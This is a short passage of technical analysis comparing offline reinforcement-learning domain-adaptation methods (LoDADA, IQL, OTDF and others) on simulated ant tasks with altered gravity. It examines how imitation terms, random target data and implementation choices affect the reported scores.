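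LoDADA's results with random target recordings fit this explanation. For the ant in five times normal gravity, the score fell from 48.3 to 2.1 when a recording of random actions replaced the partly trained policy's recording, even though random actions can still show how a robot responds. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation* attributes the drop to poor coverage and weak supervision, but the imitation term would also pull the policy towards random actions. Adding the same kind of term to plain IQL raised its total on eight tasks from 275 to 291, while LoDADA scored 316, so imitation explains only part of the gain.

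With the ant's gravity halved, LoDADA scored 18.6 and pooled IQL scored 10.5. Both are below the 29.8 in *RIFT* for IQL trained, apparently, on only the target recording of the same task, a gap that is easy to miss when a comparison omits that baseline. OTDF scored 16.8 in LoDADA's comparison but 45.1 in STC's, although IQL, DARA and IGDF had nearly the same scores in both. On this task, the choice of implementation mattered more than the choice between several of the methods.
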